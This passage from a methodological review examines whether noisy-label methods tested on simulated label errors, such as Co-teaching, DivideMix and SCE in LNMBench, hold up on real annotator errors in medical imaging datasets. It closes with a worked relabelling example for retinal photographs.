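| VolMinNet | 54.0 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
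| SCE | 56.2 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| Co-teaching+ | 66.1 | 46.8 | 51.5 | 19.7 |
| CoDis | 86.1 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 34.3 |
| JoCoR | 54.5 | 41.3 | 63.1 | 35.0 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |

On PathMNIST, Co-teaching beat the baseline by 30 points and DivideMix beat it by 26. Both trailed the baseline on all three real datasets, by 8 and 5 points respectively on DRTiD. SCE, by contrast, beat the baseline by nearly 10 points on DRTiD, even though at 50% noise it was no better on PathMNIST, about 13 points worse on BloodMNIST and about 10 points worse on OrganCMNIST.

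The overall ranking in LNMBench hides this reversal because it averages accuracy across symmetric, instance-dependent and real noise. Co-teaching and DISC rank highest, even though both did worse than the baseline on every real dataset.

Ma and colleagues' description of the DRTiD results also conflicts with their table. They write that only SCE beat the baseline at the last epochs, but in the table CDR, VolMinNet and Co-teaching+ also beat it, Co-teaching+ by only 0.4 points. They describe a gap of 15.45 points between CDR's validation and last-epoch scores, but the scores in the table differ by 1.8 points.

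Some results from simulated noise did carry over to real noise. Under instance-dependent and real noise, excluding the tests at 90% noise, CDR beat the baseline at the last epochs on all seven datasets, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. T-Revision did worse than the baseline on all three real datasets, as it had on all four simulated ones at 50% noise.

The choice of epoch changes the picture for some methods:

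| Method | PathMNIST, best | PathMNIST, validation | PathMNIST, last | DRTiD, best | DRTiD, validation | DRTiD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 59.4 | 46.4 |
| SCE | 90.4 | 90.4 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Co-teaching | 91.9 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 48.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| DivideMix | 92.3 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 41.1 |

Co-teaching and DivideMix did worse than the baseline on DRTiD by all three scores, so training for too long doesn't explain their reversal there. It does explain SCE's win, since under the validation rule the baseline reached 59.4%, higher than any of the ten specialised methods. On Kaggle DR+, DivideMix was level with the baseline by the validation score (67.4% against 67.2%), so most of its 12-point deficit at the end developed late in training. For a team with labels like these, stopping early may help more than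 using a specialised method.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for DRTiD. About 48% of the eyes are healthy, so a model that labelled every eye healthy would score higher than the baseline did at its last epoch. DISC recognised almost nothing except healthy eyes, yet its accuracy was within about a percentage point of the baseline's. Co-teaching did roughly as well as the baseline on the three mildest grades but recognised no severe or proliferative disease, which would make it useless for finding the patients who most need treatment.

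### Rare classes look like wrong labels

Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to class imbalance. A network trains on few examples of a rare class, so it learns that class late, and until then even correctly labelled rare cases have high losses. A method that keeps only low-loss cases therefore discards these cases as if they were labelling errors, making the class even harder to learn.

They traced this process in DermaMNIST, where the label errors are simulated, so real annotation noise cannot be the cause. About 67% of the images show ordinary moles, while the two rarest classes, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, together make up less than 3%. At 20% noise, Co-teaching leaves out roughly 1,400 of the 7,008 training images, which is more than enough to include all 180 or so images of the two rare classes. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled moles, dropped every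 correctly labelled image of the two rare classes early in training, and ended with zero accuracy on both.

| Last-epoch accuracy on DermaMNIST | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 80.0 | 55.4 |
| CDR | 82.0 | 57.8 |
| Co-teaching | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| CoDis | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| DivideMix | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| DISC | 79.5 | 68.2 |

At 20% noise, the methods that select cases already trailed the baseline. At 50% they beat it, but so would a model that called every lesion a mole, which would score about 67%. DivideMix's two scores are almost exactly the same as that model's. Ma and colleagues found that even at 50% noise, DISC, CoDis and Co-teaching did worse than the baseline on most classes other than moles.

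In Li and Wang's experiments, Co-teaching failed on the same two skin conditions, and on a third, under asymmetric noise. Their measurements suggest that the kind of noise matters as well as the imbalance. With 40% of the labels wrong, they kept the roughly 40% of cases with the lowest losses. Of the labels they kept, 95% were correct under symmetric noise, but only 82% were under asymmetric noise. Low loss is a weaker sign of a correct label when the wrong labels are plausible. However, plausible errors did not make Co-teaching collapse on the more balanced blood-cell images, so the collapse probably also required imbalance.

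Class imbalance alone doesn't explain the reversal on DRTiD, where the largest class is only about 13 times the size of the smallest. Ma and colleagues tested a more severe imbalance by removing training images from PathMNIST until that ratio reached 100. At 50% noise, Co-teaching's last-epoch lead over the baseline shrank from 30 points to 16, and DivideMix's from 26 to 15. Co-teaching and DISC fell behind the baseline on the rare classes, but all the selection methods tested still had higher overall accuracy.

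Co-teaching can also fail without much imbalance. Ju and colleagues tested it on classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant, with about two benign images for each malignant one. Its best-epoch AUC was 1.0 to 2.4 points below the baseline's at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. They placed the simulated errors according to a network's training loss, which may have made the errors unusually hard for a loss-based method to find. The two broad classes also contain eight diagnoses, some rare, so the method could still have been discarding unusual lesions.

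Ma and colleagues tried to fix DivideMix and DISC with a set of changes called MedSSL. They softened the labels early in training, added the extra loss term from SCE, and set a separate threshold for each class so that the methods would keep more rare cases. DISC's last-epoch accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. These were the highest last-epoch scores on each dataset. DivideMix gained 9 to 14 points.

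These gains fit the rare-class explanation but don't establish it, because Ma and colleagues made the three changes together. Their threshold formula also appears to be reversed. As printed, it gives the rarest class the threshold meant for the most common class, and vice versa. If the code follows the formula, the improvement must come mainly from the other two changes.

### Other differences between the datasets

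Attributing the reversal to real noise would require two tests that differ only in their noise. PathMNIST and DRTiD differ in almost everything:

| | PathMNIST | DRTiD |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognising types of tissue | Grading the severity of one disease |
| Classes | Nine, of similar size | Five, of very unequal size |
| Training images | 89,996 | 1,600 |
| Image width | 224 pixels | 512 pixels |
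| Images per training batch | 128 | 16 |
| Source of wrong labels | A neural network | People |
| Noise rate | 50% | Probably about 43% |

Several of these differences could hurt selection methods in particular. Discarding 40% of the cases leaves plenty of data when there are 90,000 images, but it leaves fewer than 1,000 of DRTiD's 1,600. Co-teaching also ranks losses within each batch, and a batch of 16 photographs contains proliferative disease only about half the time. When it does, co-teaching is usually ranking the loss for that one eye against the losses for 15 others that are easier to learn.

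The selection methods also had an advantage on simulated noise, because Ma and colleagues could give them the exact noise rate. With real labels, somebody has to estimate that rate, and the methods keep wrong labels if the estimate is too low or discard correct ones if it is too high.

Li and Tarroni (2024), in *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning*, estimate the noise rate from a network's losses. They corrupt labels in several medical datasets at known rates, train an ordinary network on each, and record how the losses are distributed. They then fit a linear regression to predict the noise rate from that distribution, the number of images and the number of classes. For a new dataset, they estimate the rate, remove slightly fewer high-loss cases than the estimate implies, and retrain on the rest. They tested the method on five benchmark datasets and one with real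 noise, and report that it outperformed existing methods, particularly at high noise rates.

The estimator may not transfer well to annotators' errors, though. It is fitted on labels corrupted at random, which are hard for networks to learn. Human errors on everyday photographs were easier to learn, and the regression would count a wrong label with a low loss as correct, so it would probably underestimate the noise rate. The regression also has a coefficient for each of 1,000 loss intervals, and fitting that many reliably would take far more corrupted training runs than a handful of datasets is likely to supply.

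### What the real datasets contain

The term "real noise" also oversimplifies the three real datasets. *Cross-Field Transformer for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading on Two-field Fundus Images* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced DRTiD, which contains two photographs of each of 1,550 eyes, one centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc. Three ophthalmologists graded the eyes independently, and a more experienced one settled their disagreements. The resulting grades are a reasonably strong reference, although this process can't correct mistakes shared by all three.

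The noisy labels in DRTiD are harder to trace. Ma and colleagues attribute them to community health workers, but Hou and colleagues do not mention such labels in their description of the dataset. The noisy labels may come from the screening programme that supplied the photographs. Until somebody documents who assigned them and under what conditions, it is difficult to say which annotators a result on DRTiD applies to.

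A reference grade in DRTiD also describes the whole eye rather than a single photograph. If the only lesion lies at the edge of the retina, it may appear in one photograph but not the other, which then has a label that its image doesn't support. Hou and colleagues warn that assigning the eye's grade to each photograph causes significant label noise. LNMBench counts the photographs individually, so it probably has this problem in both its training and its test labels. When Hou and colleagues trained an ordinary network on single photographs with the expert grades, it reached 70.9% accuracy. That is a rough ceiling for any noisy-label method on DRTiD, and it makes the baseline's 59.4% look less poor.

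Kaggle DR+ has both its error-prone original grades and a second set of labels that Ju and colleagues collected from ophthalmologists. Ma and colleagues say they adopted the relabelled version to ensure higher annotation quality, but they don't make clear which set they trained on. If they trained on the new labels, the dataset is much less noisy than its place in the benchmark implies. They also don't analyse the results further because they lack ground-truth labels, so the quality of the test labels is also uncertain.

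Ju and colleagues supplied a gold-standard test set of 1,152 photographs, 43% of which showed healthy eyes, but LNMBench seems to have used a different one. DISC scored 54% in LNMBench, and almost all the photographs it classified correctly were of healthy eyes, so healthy eyes must make up at least about 54% of that test set.

Ju and colleagues' own experiment on this collection is easier to interpret. They trained the same network once on the original grades and once on the ophthalmologists' majority vote, then tested both versions on the gold-standard photographs. Training on the majority vote raised the F1 score from 45.4 to 51.1. That gain is larger than CDR's gain over the baseline on any LNMBench dataset, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

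CheXpert raises the most doubts. Its labels record whether each finding is present, absent or uncertain, and an X-ray can have several findings. Ma and colleagues counted uncertain findings as absent, kept five common conditions and removed the training X-rays that still had more than one of them. If a report describes fluid in the lungs and adds that fluid around them cannot be excluded, the X-ray enters the training set only as a case of fluid in the lungs. If there was also fluid around the lungs, the experimenters' rule caused the error, not the radiologist or the software.

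The test labels follow a different rule. Eight radiologists annotated the official test set, which counts a finding as present if they considered it uncertain but likely. The same borderline finding can therefore be labelled negative in training and positive in the test, which lowers the score of a method that fits the training labels faithfully.

LNMBench's CheXpert test set also seems to be very small. Most of the accuracies are whole multiples of 1/137, which suggests that only 137 X-rays were left after those with multiple findings were removed. SCE's 3.4-point lead over the baseline would then amount to about five X-rays and Co-teaching's 1.8-point deficit to two or three, and neither difference would be distinguishable from chance. DivideMix's 16-point deficit would be about 22 X-rays, which is harder to attribute to chance, but on the validation score it trailed by only one point.

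### The opposite result on DRTiD

An earlier study found that DivideMix worked very well on DRTiD. *QMix* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that tries to separate good-quality photographs with wrong labels from photographs too poor to grade. The paper compares it with a baseline and seven other methods on five datasets of retinal images graded for diabetic retinopathy. One dataset, DDR, has simulated errors, and the other four have real ones. The scores below are weighted kappas multiplied by 100. "Best" is the epoch with the best validation result, and "last" is the average of the final ten epochs.

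| Dataset | Wrong labels | Baseline, best | DivideMix, best | Baseline, last | DivideMix, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | 50% symmetric | 81.4 | 83.6 | 39.7 | 71.1 |
| DDR | 50% asymmetric | 79.3 | 79.4 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
| DRTiD | Real | 72.0 | 78.3 | 51.3 | 74.9 |
| DeepDRiD | Real | 91.7 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| EyeQ | Real | 78.4 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| DRAC | Real | 82.5 | 83.1 | 74.1 | 81.8 |

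On DRTiD, DivideMix scored 24 points above the baseline, but in LNMBench it scored 5 points below. The scoring measures differ, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. A model that gives every eye the same grade has a weighted kappa of zero, so DivideMix's score of 74.9 shows that it had learned to distinguish the grades. Junlin Hou is a lead author of both studies and of the paper that introduced DRTiD, so unfamiliarity with the data isn't the reason either.

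The studies trained their models differently and on different data. Hou and colleagues used smaller images, started from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, and adjusted some settings to the noise rate. Ma and colleagues used the optimiser and learning rate that each method's inventors had recommended, mostly for everyday photographs, and don't mention pre-training. The QMix version of DRTiD has 2,698 training photographs, 698 of them too poor to grade. Of the other 2,000, 850 have a wrong grade, hence the estimate of about 43% noise.

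The QMix results weaken the case that methods developed on simulated noise fail on real noise. DivideMix beat the baseline on DDR and on three of the four real datasets, but did worse than the baseline on EyeQ at both the best and the last epochs. The evidence for agreement between simulated and real noise is also limited. Hou and colleagues counted the wrongly graded photographs of good quality only in DRTiD, so the amount of label noise in the other three real datasets is unknown, and DivideMix's lead on DDR was small or absent at the best epoch. Still, two studies of the same photographs reached opposite conclusions about the same method, so the settings probably matter at least as much as the source of the errors.

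### Rushed tumour outlines

In *Label Cleaning Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Saoud and colleagues (2022) put simulated and human errors on the same images, which avoids the differences between datasets. They wanted to turn rough tumour outlines on pathology slides into accurate ones. They used 120 slides of lymph node, liver and colorectal tissue, with detailed expert outlines as the reference. They cut each slide into small patches, labelled each patch as tumour or normal according to a rough outline, and tried to find and correct the wrong labels.

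They produced the rough outlines in three ways, two by simulation and one by collecting real errors. In the first simulation, they flipped patch labels at random, at rates of up to 50%. In the second, they kept only the largest tumour area, enlarged it and smoothed its shape. If a slide had just one tumour area, as nearly all the colorectal slides did, they cut it in half. To collect real errors, they asked two senior pathology residents to outline the tumours with only 30 seconds per slide.

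They compared their own method, LC-MIL, with Rank Pruning and DkNN. LC-MIL trains a network on small groups of patches with the same label, so that a few wrong labels in a group do less harm. Rank Pruning removes the patches whose labels a classifier scores as least credible, then trains again. DkNN changes a patch's label if it differs from the labels of the most similar patches.

LC-MIL did best overall on both the simulated and the human outlines. The simulated tests therefore predicted the overall winner, though it was the researchers' own method. They did not predict the result for the residents' colorectal outlines, where DkNN did best and LC-MIL came second. DkNN had the lowest scores on simulated errors.

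The residents' errors explain why. On colorectal slides they rarely missed any tumour, and their outlines were mostly just rough at the edges. DkNN suited these outlines because it made small local corrections and left the rest alone. LC-MIL was better at finding missed tumour, but it sometimes mistook normal colon lining for cancer. The simulation had removed half of the tumour annotation from most of these slides, so it favoured a method that could recover large missing areas, which the residents had seldom left out.

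The error rates of the simulated and human outlines were not matched, so some of the change in ranking could reflect the amount of noise. The time limit also makes the residents' outlines an unusual example of real noise, since pathologists who annotate research data normally take much longer. But the slides, the reference outlines and the methods were the same throughout, which rules out most alternative explanations for the reversal in LNMBench.

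## How designers justify simulation and which claims it supports

Wang and colleagues simulated rough tumour outlines before asking residents for real ones, because simulation let them easily control the amount and type of error. Other designers say that simulation gives them known true labels, makes results repeatable, isolates one cause, or makes up for a shortage of real data. Each of these arguments has some merit, but none shows that the simulated errors resemble the ones annotators make.

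### Knowing the true labels

Renjie He tested STAPLE on artificial ellipses because only an exact outline allows a rigorous check of the mathematics. Clinical scans would have added complications, such as differences in brightness and annotators' instructions, that could hide the effect. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst had even more reason to simulate, because nobody knows how consistent the annotators of a real dataset are. Their measure of agreement should fall steadily as annotators become less consistent. With simulated annotators, they could add noise step by step and confirm that the score fell without sudden jumps.

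Most medical benchmarks start from real images, and their reference labels are assumed to be correct. In *Weakly supervised regression enables interpretable tumor detection in whole-slide histopathology*, D’Amato, van der Laak and Ciompi (2025) trained models on the percentage of each slide that is tumour, then tested how well the training withstood errors in that percentage. In four of their five datasets, the percentages treated as correct came from segmentation software.

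Gu and colleagues defend this kind of assumption for everyday photographs by arguing that the original errors are far fewer than the injected ones. That argument is less convincing in medicine, where realistic noise rates are low and the original labels may be poor. If 5% of the labels in a two-class task are already wrong, comparing "0%" with "10%" injected noise actually compares 5% with 14%. A better defence is that experimenters always know which labels they changed, so they can measure the effect of additional errors even when the starting labels are imperfect. The test labels still need to be accurate, because errors in them can hide or reverse a difference between methods.

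### Changing the noise rate and nothing else

Gu and colleagues point out that nobody can set the level or type of noise in a real dataset, which makes its effects hard to study. Simulated annotators let them build datasets of the same size with different class balances, and they found that noise did more harm as class sizes became more unequal. Wang and colleagues randomly flipped labels at rates of 10%, 20% and 40% on the same four slides to decide how many patches their method should group together. Groups of about ten generally worked well, but smaller groups worked best at 10% noise.

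In practice, the noise rate seldom changes without the kinds of error changing too. An inexperienced annotator makes more errors than an expert, and different ones. Even in a simulation, it can be hard to change only the rate. Gu and colleagues raised it mostly by training their rater models for less time, which probably also changed the kinds of errors the models made.

A curve showing accuracy falling as random label flips increase may describe a situation that no hospital will face. If the designer repeats the experiment with a second type of noise, the results are still useful for separating the effect of the amount of noise from that of its type. If the methods rank the same under both types, the choice between them depends less on how closely the simulation matches real noise.

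### Repeating and comparing results

Ma and colleagues included symmetric noise in LNMBench because it is controlled and widely used, which they say allows a fair comparison of methods. Anyone with the dataset, the exact noise rule and the random seed can produce the same wrong labels.

The scores can still be impossible to compare. On PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* reports 89.8% accuracy for its own classifier and 58.0% for the best competitor. In LNMBench, the unprotected cross-entropy baseline scored 93.0% at the same nominal noise rate when Ma and colleagues used noisy validation labels to choose the epoch, and 52.3% when they averaged the last five epochs. The new classifier's accuracy is slightly below the first baseline figure and far above the second.

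Designers can fix much of this by publishing more than a noise rate. Gu and colleagues released their corrupted datasets, so nobody has to guess how they made the errors. Publishing a stopping rule and the settings for each method would also help. But a repeatable test can still be unrealistic, and then every laboratory will get the same misleading result.

### Isolating one cause

DINOv3, an image model pre-trained without labels, had improved results on several chest X-ray datasets with unreliable labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses simulation to test whether this was because DINOv3 tolerates wrong labels better. The researchers corrupted the training labels of VinDr-CXR at rates from 10% to 40% and compared DINOv3 with two other initializations. If noise tolerance were the reason, DINOv3's lead should grow with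 the noise. Comparing real datasets with better and worse labels would not settle this, because such datasets also differ in their patients and scanners.

The result applies only to the noise that the experimenter actually injected, which may differ from what was intended. To approximate the errors in unreliable labels, the researchers deleted true findings at the stated rate and added false ones at a quarter of that rate. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so the lower rate can still produce more errors. For a finding present in 5% of 10,000 X-rays, the 20% setting deletes 100 true labels and adds 475 false ones. False findings outnumber missed ones whenever fewer than a fifth of the X-rays show the finding. A designer could avoid this by setting the number of false labels instead of their rate.

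Islam and colleagues offer an optional setting that isolates a cause more strictly. It keeps only the images that every network labels correctly before blur or another defect is added, so any disagreement afterwards must come from the defect. However, it also discards the images that were ambiguous from the start, on which human annotators probably make many of their errors. They recommend turning the setting off when keeping the full dataset or its class balance matters more.

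### The shortage of real data

Few medical datasets have both real noisy labels and reliable reference labels, and Ma and colleagues call this shortage a barrier to understanding why methods fail. The shortage is a good reason to simulate, but it doesn't make a simulation more accurate.

Collecting a little real data can also take less work than designers imply. Each resident in Wang and colleagues' study needed only an hour to outline all 120 slides, although the comparison depended on expert outlines that already existed. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract disease labels from CT reports, then had a radiologist check a sample of 565. Only three labels clearly marked a disease as present when the radiologist judged it absent. More often, labels marked a disease as uncertain when the radiologist considered it present. A designer who knew this would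 simulate cautious labels instead of flipping labels at random.

### Three questions about a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the benchmark. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. The quantum-circuit paper narrows its conclusion in this way, claiming superiority only under symmetric noise.

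The conditions fall into standard types, four of which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the social sciences. One of them, statistical validity, concerns whether there are enough data to trust an estimate. The other three correspond to questions about a noise benchmark.

An experiment has internal validity if it can show that the injected noise caused the effect. Simulation is strong here because the images and the model stay the same while randomly chosen labels change. Design choices can still weaken it. In the chest X-ray example, the number of positive labels rises from 500 to 875, so a model might do worse partly because the finding now looks more common. Giving some methods the exact noise rate, as Ma and colleagues did, can also distort the comparison.

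Simulation is much weaker at establishing construct validity, which here means that the noise represents annotator error. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a language model might leak, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text because training a new one costs too much. Fine-tuning usually goes over the text several times, so the model memorises more of it and the experiment overestimates the leak. The measured effect is real, but it comes from fine-tuning rather than from training a new model on the text.

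Simulated label errors can differ from the real errors they are meant to represent. To imitate pathologists' rough estimates, D'Amato and colleagues added a random error of up to 10, 30 or 50 percentage points in either direction to each tumour percentage, with every value in the range equally likely. For a slide that is 24% tumour, the median in their breast cancer dataset, the strongest setting gives a label anywhere from −26% to 74% unless a cut-off removes the impossible values. A pathologist is unlikely to make an error as large as 50 points. The added errors are also as likely to be too high as too low, so the test doesn't cover pathologists who habitually overestimate.

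Even when the noise is real, a result can lack external validity, meaning that it doesn't hold elsewhere. In a study by Li and colleagues, Chinese radiologists re-read scans from a public collection that were labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Only 33.9% of the scans showed a hernia that was reportable under local practice. A label that is correct in one hospital may therefore be an error in another, and a transition matrix measured in one may not apply in the other.

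Ma and colleagues describe their tests on real clinical labels as a check of external validity. But because PathMNIST and DRTiD differ in much more than their noise, the reversal in LNMBench could reflect a failure of construct validity, external validity or both.

### Matching designs to claims

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | A coding fault, or a method that fails under easy conditions | That a method copes with annotators' errors |
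| Asymmetric noise with invented rates | Sensitivity to the confusions the designer chose | That annotators make those errors at those rates |
| Noise from an estimated matrix | Sensitivity to known confusions | The effect of errors that cluster on difficult cases |
| Instance-dependent noise | Whether the placement of errors matters | That doctors err on the same cases |
| Matched control | Whether human errors do more or less harm than class-based noise with the same matrix | That the gap is the same for other annotators |
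| Real noise with expert-labelled test cases | How methods perform on that dataset | Why they differ, or how they perform elsewhere |

None of these designs alone supports a claim that a method will help in a given hospital. Even a test on the hospital's own archive does not establish how the method will perform with new patients, staff or scanners.

Symmetric noise is useful for the basic check in the first row. In a yes-or-no task, swapping every label should reverse the model's ranking, so an AUC of 0.856 should become about 0.144. Li and colleagues did this and got 0.135. A result near 0.856 would have suggested that the corrupted labels never reached the training code.

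### Whether simulated harm is a lower bound

If simulated errors were always milder than real ones, real noise would reduce accuracy at least as much as simulated noise does, and a team could safely reject any method that failed the benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that realistic label errors harm training more than simpler synthetic ones. Human errors on CIFAR-10 did more damage to ordinary training than synthetic errors with the same noise transition matrix. Gu and colleagues found their rater-model noise harder than random flips on two-class tasks, but easier on most tasks with more classes.

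Li and colleagues also found random flips far more harmful than a more realistic kind of error. Flipping 40% of their labels at random cut the AUC from 0.856 to 0.529, close to guessing. Relabelling every uncertain finding instead gave an AUC of 0.828 when the findings were marked absent, 0.785 when they were marked present, and 0.770 when they were marked at random. The two tests did not change the same number of labels, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the type of noise. Relabelling the uncertain findings, which their usual training ignores, also left all the definite labels intact, whereas random flips corrupted those too, at a rate close to the 50% at which two-class labels carry no information.

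Rejecting methods that fail a simulation is also risky. Co-teaching and ELR did badly on simulated errors in CIFAR-10 but well on human ones, and DkNN showed the same pattern on Wang and colleagues' colorectal slides.

In other cases, simulation predicted the results with real labels fairly well. *LARP* reports similar results with uniform noise and human labels, and *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that learning from the images without labels first helped with real annotation errors as well as synthetic noise. Because the evidence is mixed, the harm measured in simulation is not a general lower bound on the harm from real errors. A team could treat it as a rough minimum if a matched control on similar images and annotators had already shown that human errors were worse.

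### A stronger study

A study that wants to say something about clinical labels can combine simulation with a modest amount of relabelling:

1. **Relabel a sample.** Several experts label a random sample independently, without seeing the recorded labels, and then settle their differences.
2. **Estimate the rate and structure of the noise.** The researchers calculate a noise rate with its margin of error and a transition matrix. They also check whether errors are more common on cases that the experts found difficult.
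3. **Simulate at and around those values.** A range of rates covers the uncertainty in the estimate, and a second type of noise shows whether the ranking depends on the simulator.
4. **Include real noise and a matched control.** The researchers train each method on the original labels and on matched synthetic ones.
5. **Keep expert-labelled test data.** Nobody uses these labels to train a model or choose its settings.
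6. **Tune without clean labels.** The researchers choose settings and stopping points with noisy validation labels, and give methods an estimated noise rate instead of the exact one.
7. **Report results for each class.** The report also gives the number of test cases in each class.

Tuning can change the results substantially. In Ma and colleagues' tests on BloodMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, SCE reached 86.8% at its best epoch but only 76.2% at the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels. Reporting only the best epoch would overstate the performance a hospital would get, in this case by about ten points.

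### Relabelling 500 of 10,000 photographs

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 retinal photographs with grades from routine screening and can afford to have experts relabel 500, chosen at random. The experts find that 60 of the recorded grades are wrong, so the estimated noise rate is 12%. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 9% to 15%, or 900 to 1,500 wrong labels in the whole collection.

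This interval accounts only for sampling error. If the experts' reference grades are wrong in 3% of cases, independently of the recorded grades, about 13 of the 60 apparent errors are the experts' mistakes, and the true noise rate is closer to 10%.

The estimates for individual grades are much less certain. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Krause and colleagues found among ophthalmologists:

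| Reference grade | Photographs relabelled | Wrong recorded grades | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 2% to 6% |
| Mild | 40 | 27 | 68% | 52% to 80% |
| Moderate | 40 | 15 | 38% | 24% to 53% |
| Severe | 15 | 3 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| Proliferative | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4% to 62% |

The sample is large enough to rule out symmetric noise. At a 12% error rate, symmetric noise would mislabel about 48 of the healthy eyes and 5 of the mildly diseased ones, but the observed counts are 14 and 27. The sample is too small to estimate a reliable transition matrix, because its 60 errors are spread over the 20 kinds of error possible with five grades, and many cells will be empty by chance.

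It is also hard to tell whether the errors cluster on difficult photographs. Suppose the experts at first agreed on 25 of the 40 moderate cases and differed on 15, and the recorded grade was wrong for 6 of the agreed cases and 9 of the disputed ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But the reference grade is least certain for the disputed photographs, so some of the extra errors may be the experts' mistakes rather than errors in the recorded grades.

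With these data, the hospital can reasonably simulate noise of 9%, 12% and 15% by multiplying the estimated error probabilities by 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Results at 50% or 90% would be of little use. The hospital should run the simulation on a public collection with good expert grades, because its own labels already contain errors.

To allow for the small counts, designers can draw 500 photographs with replacement from the relabelled 500, recalculate the matrix and repeat the simulation, perhaps 20 times. The one mislabelled proliferative eye will be missing from about 37% of the draws, and the simulation will then have no errors for that grade. If the best method changes from draw to draw, the sample is too small to choose a method this way.

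The hospital can also compare methods without simulating anything. It can train each one on the other 9,500 photographs with their original grades, tune it on a held-back part of those grades, and score it on the 500 expert grades. Suppose one method is right on 40 photographs that a second gets wrong, and wrong on 25 that the second gets right. The first leads by three percentage points, but two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. With only five proliferative eyes, one mistake changes the accuracy for that grade by 20 percentage points.

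The hospital cannot run a matched control, because it would need a reference label for every training photograph. It would have to rely on a control run elsewhere, on a collection such as DRTiD.

The hospital could therefore claim that about one in eight of its grades disagrees with the experts and that most of the mildly diseased eyes have the wrong grade. If the simulations agreed, it could add that one method lost less accuracy than another as errors of this kind rose from 9% to 15%. It could not claim that either method reliably finds proliferative disease.

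To learn more about the rare grades, the hospital could relabel 100 photographs from each recorded grade instead of sampling at random, but it would then have to weight each grade's error rate by the number of photographs in that grade. Suppose 8,400 photographs are recorded as healthy and 5 of the 100 checked are wrong, while only 100 are recorded as proliferative and 20 of those are wrong. The plain average of the two error rates is 12.5%, but the estimated noise rate for these 8,500 photographs is 5.2%. Li and colleagues also chose their 565 labels by category, so the share of errors in their sample is not the noise rate of their dataset. Sampling by grade makes the hospital's overall estimate less precise, because only 100 checks cover the 8,400 "healthy" labels, but the test set would contain at least 80 eyes with confirmed proliferative disease instead of five.
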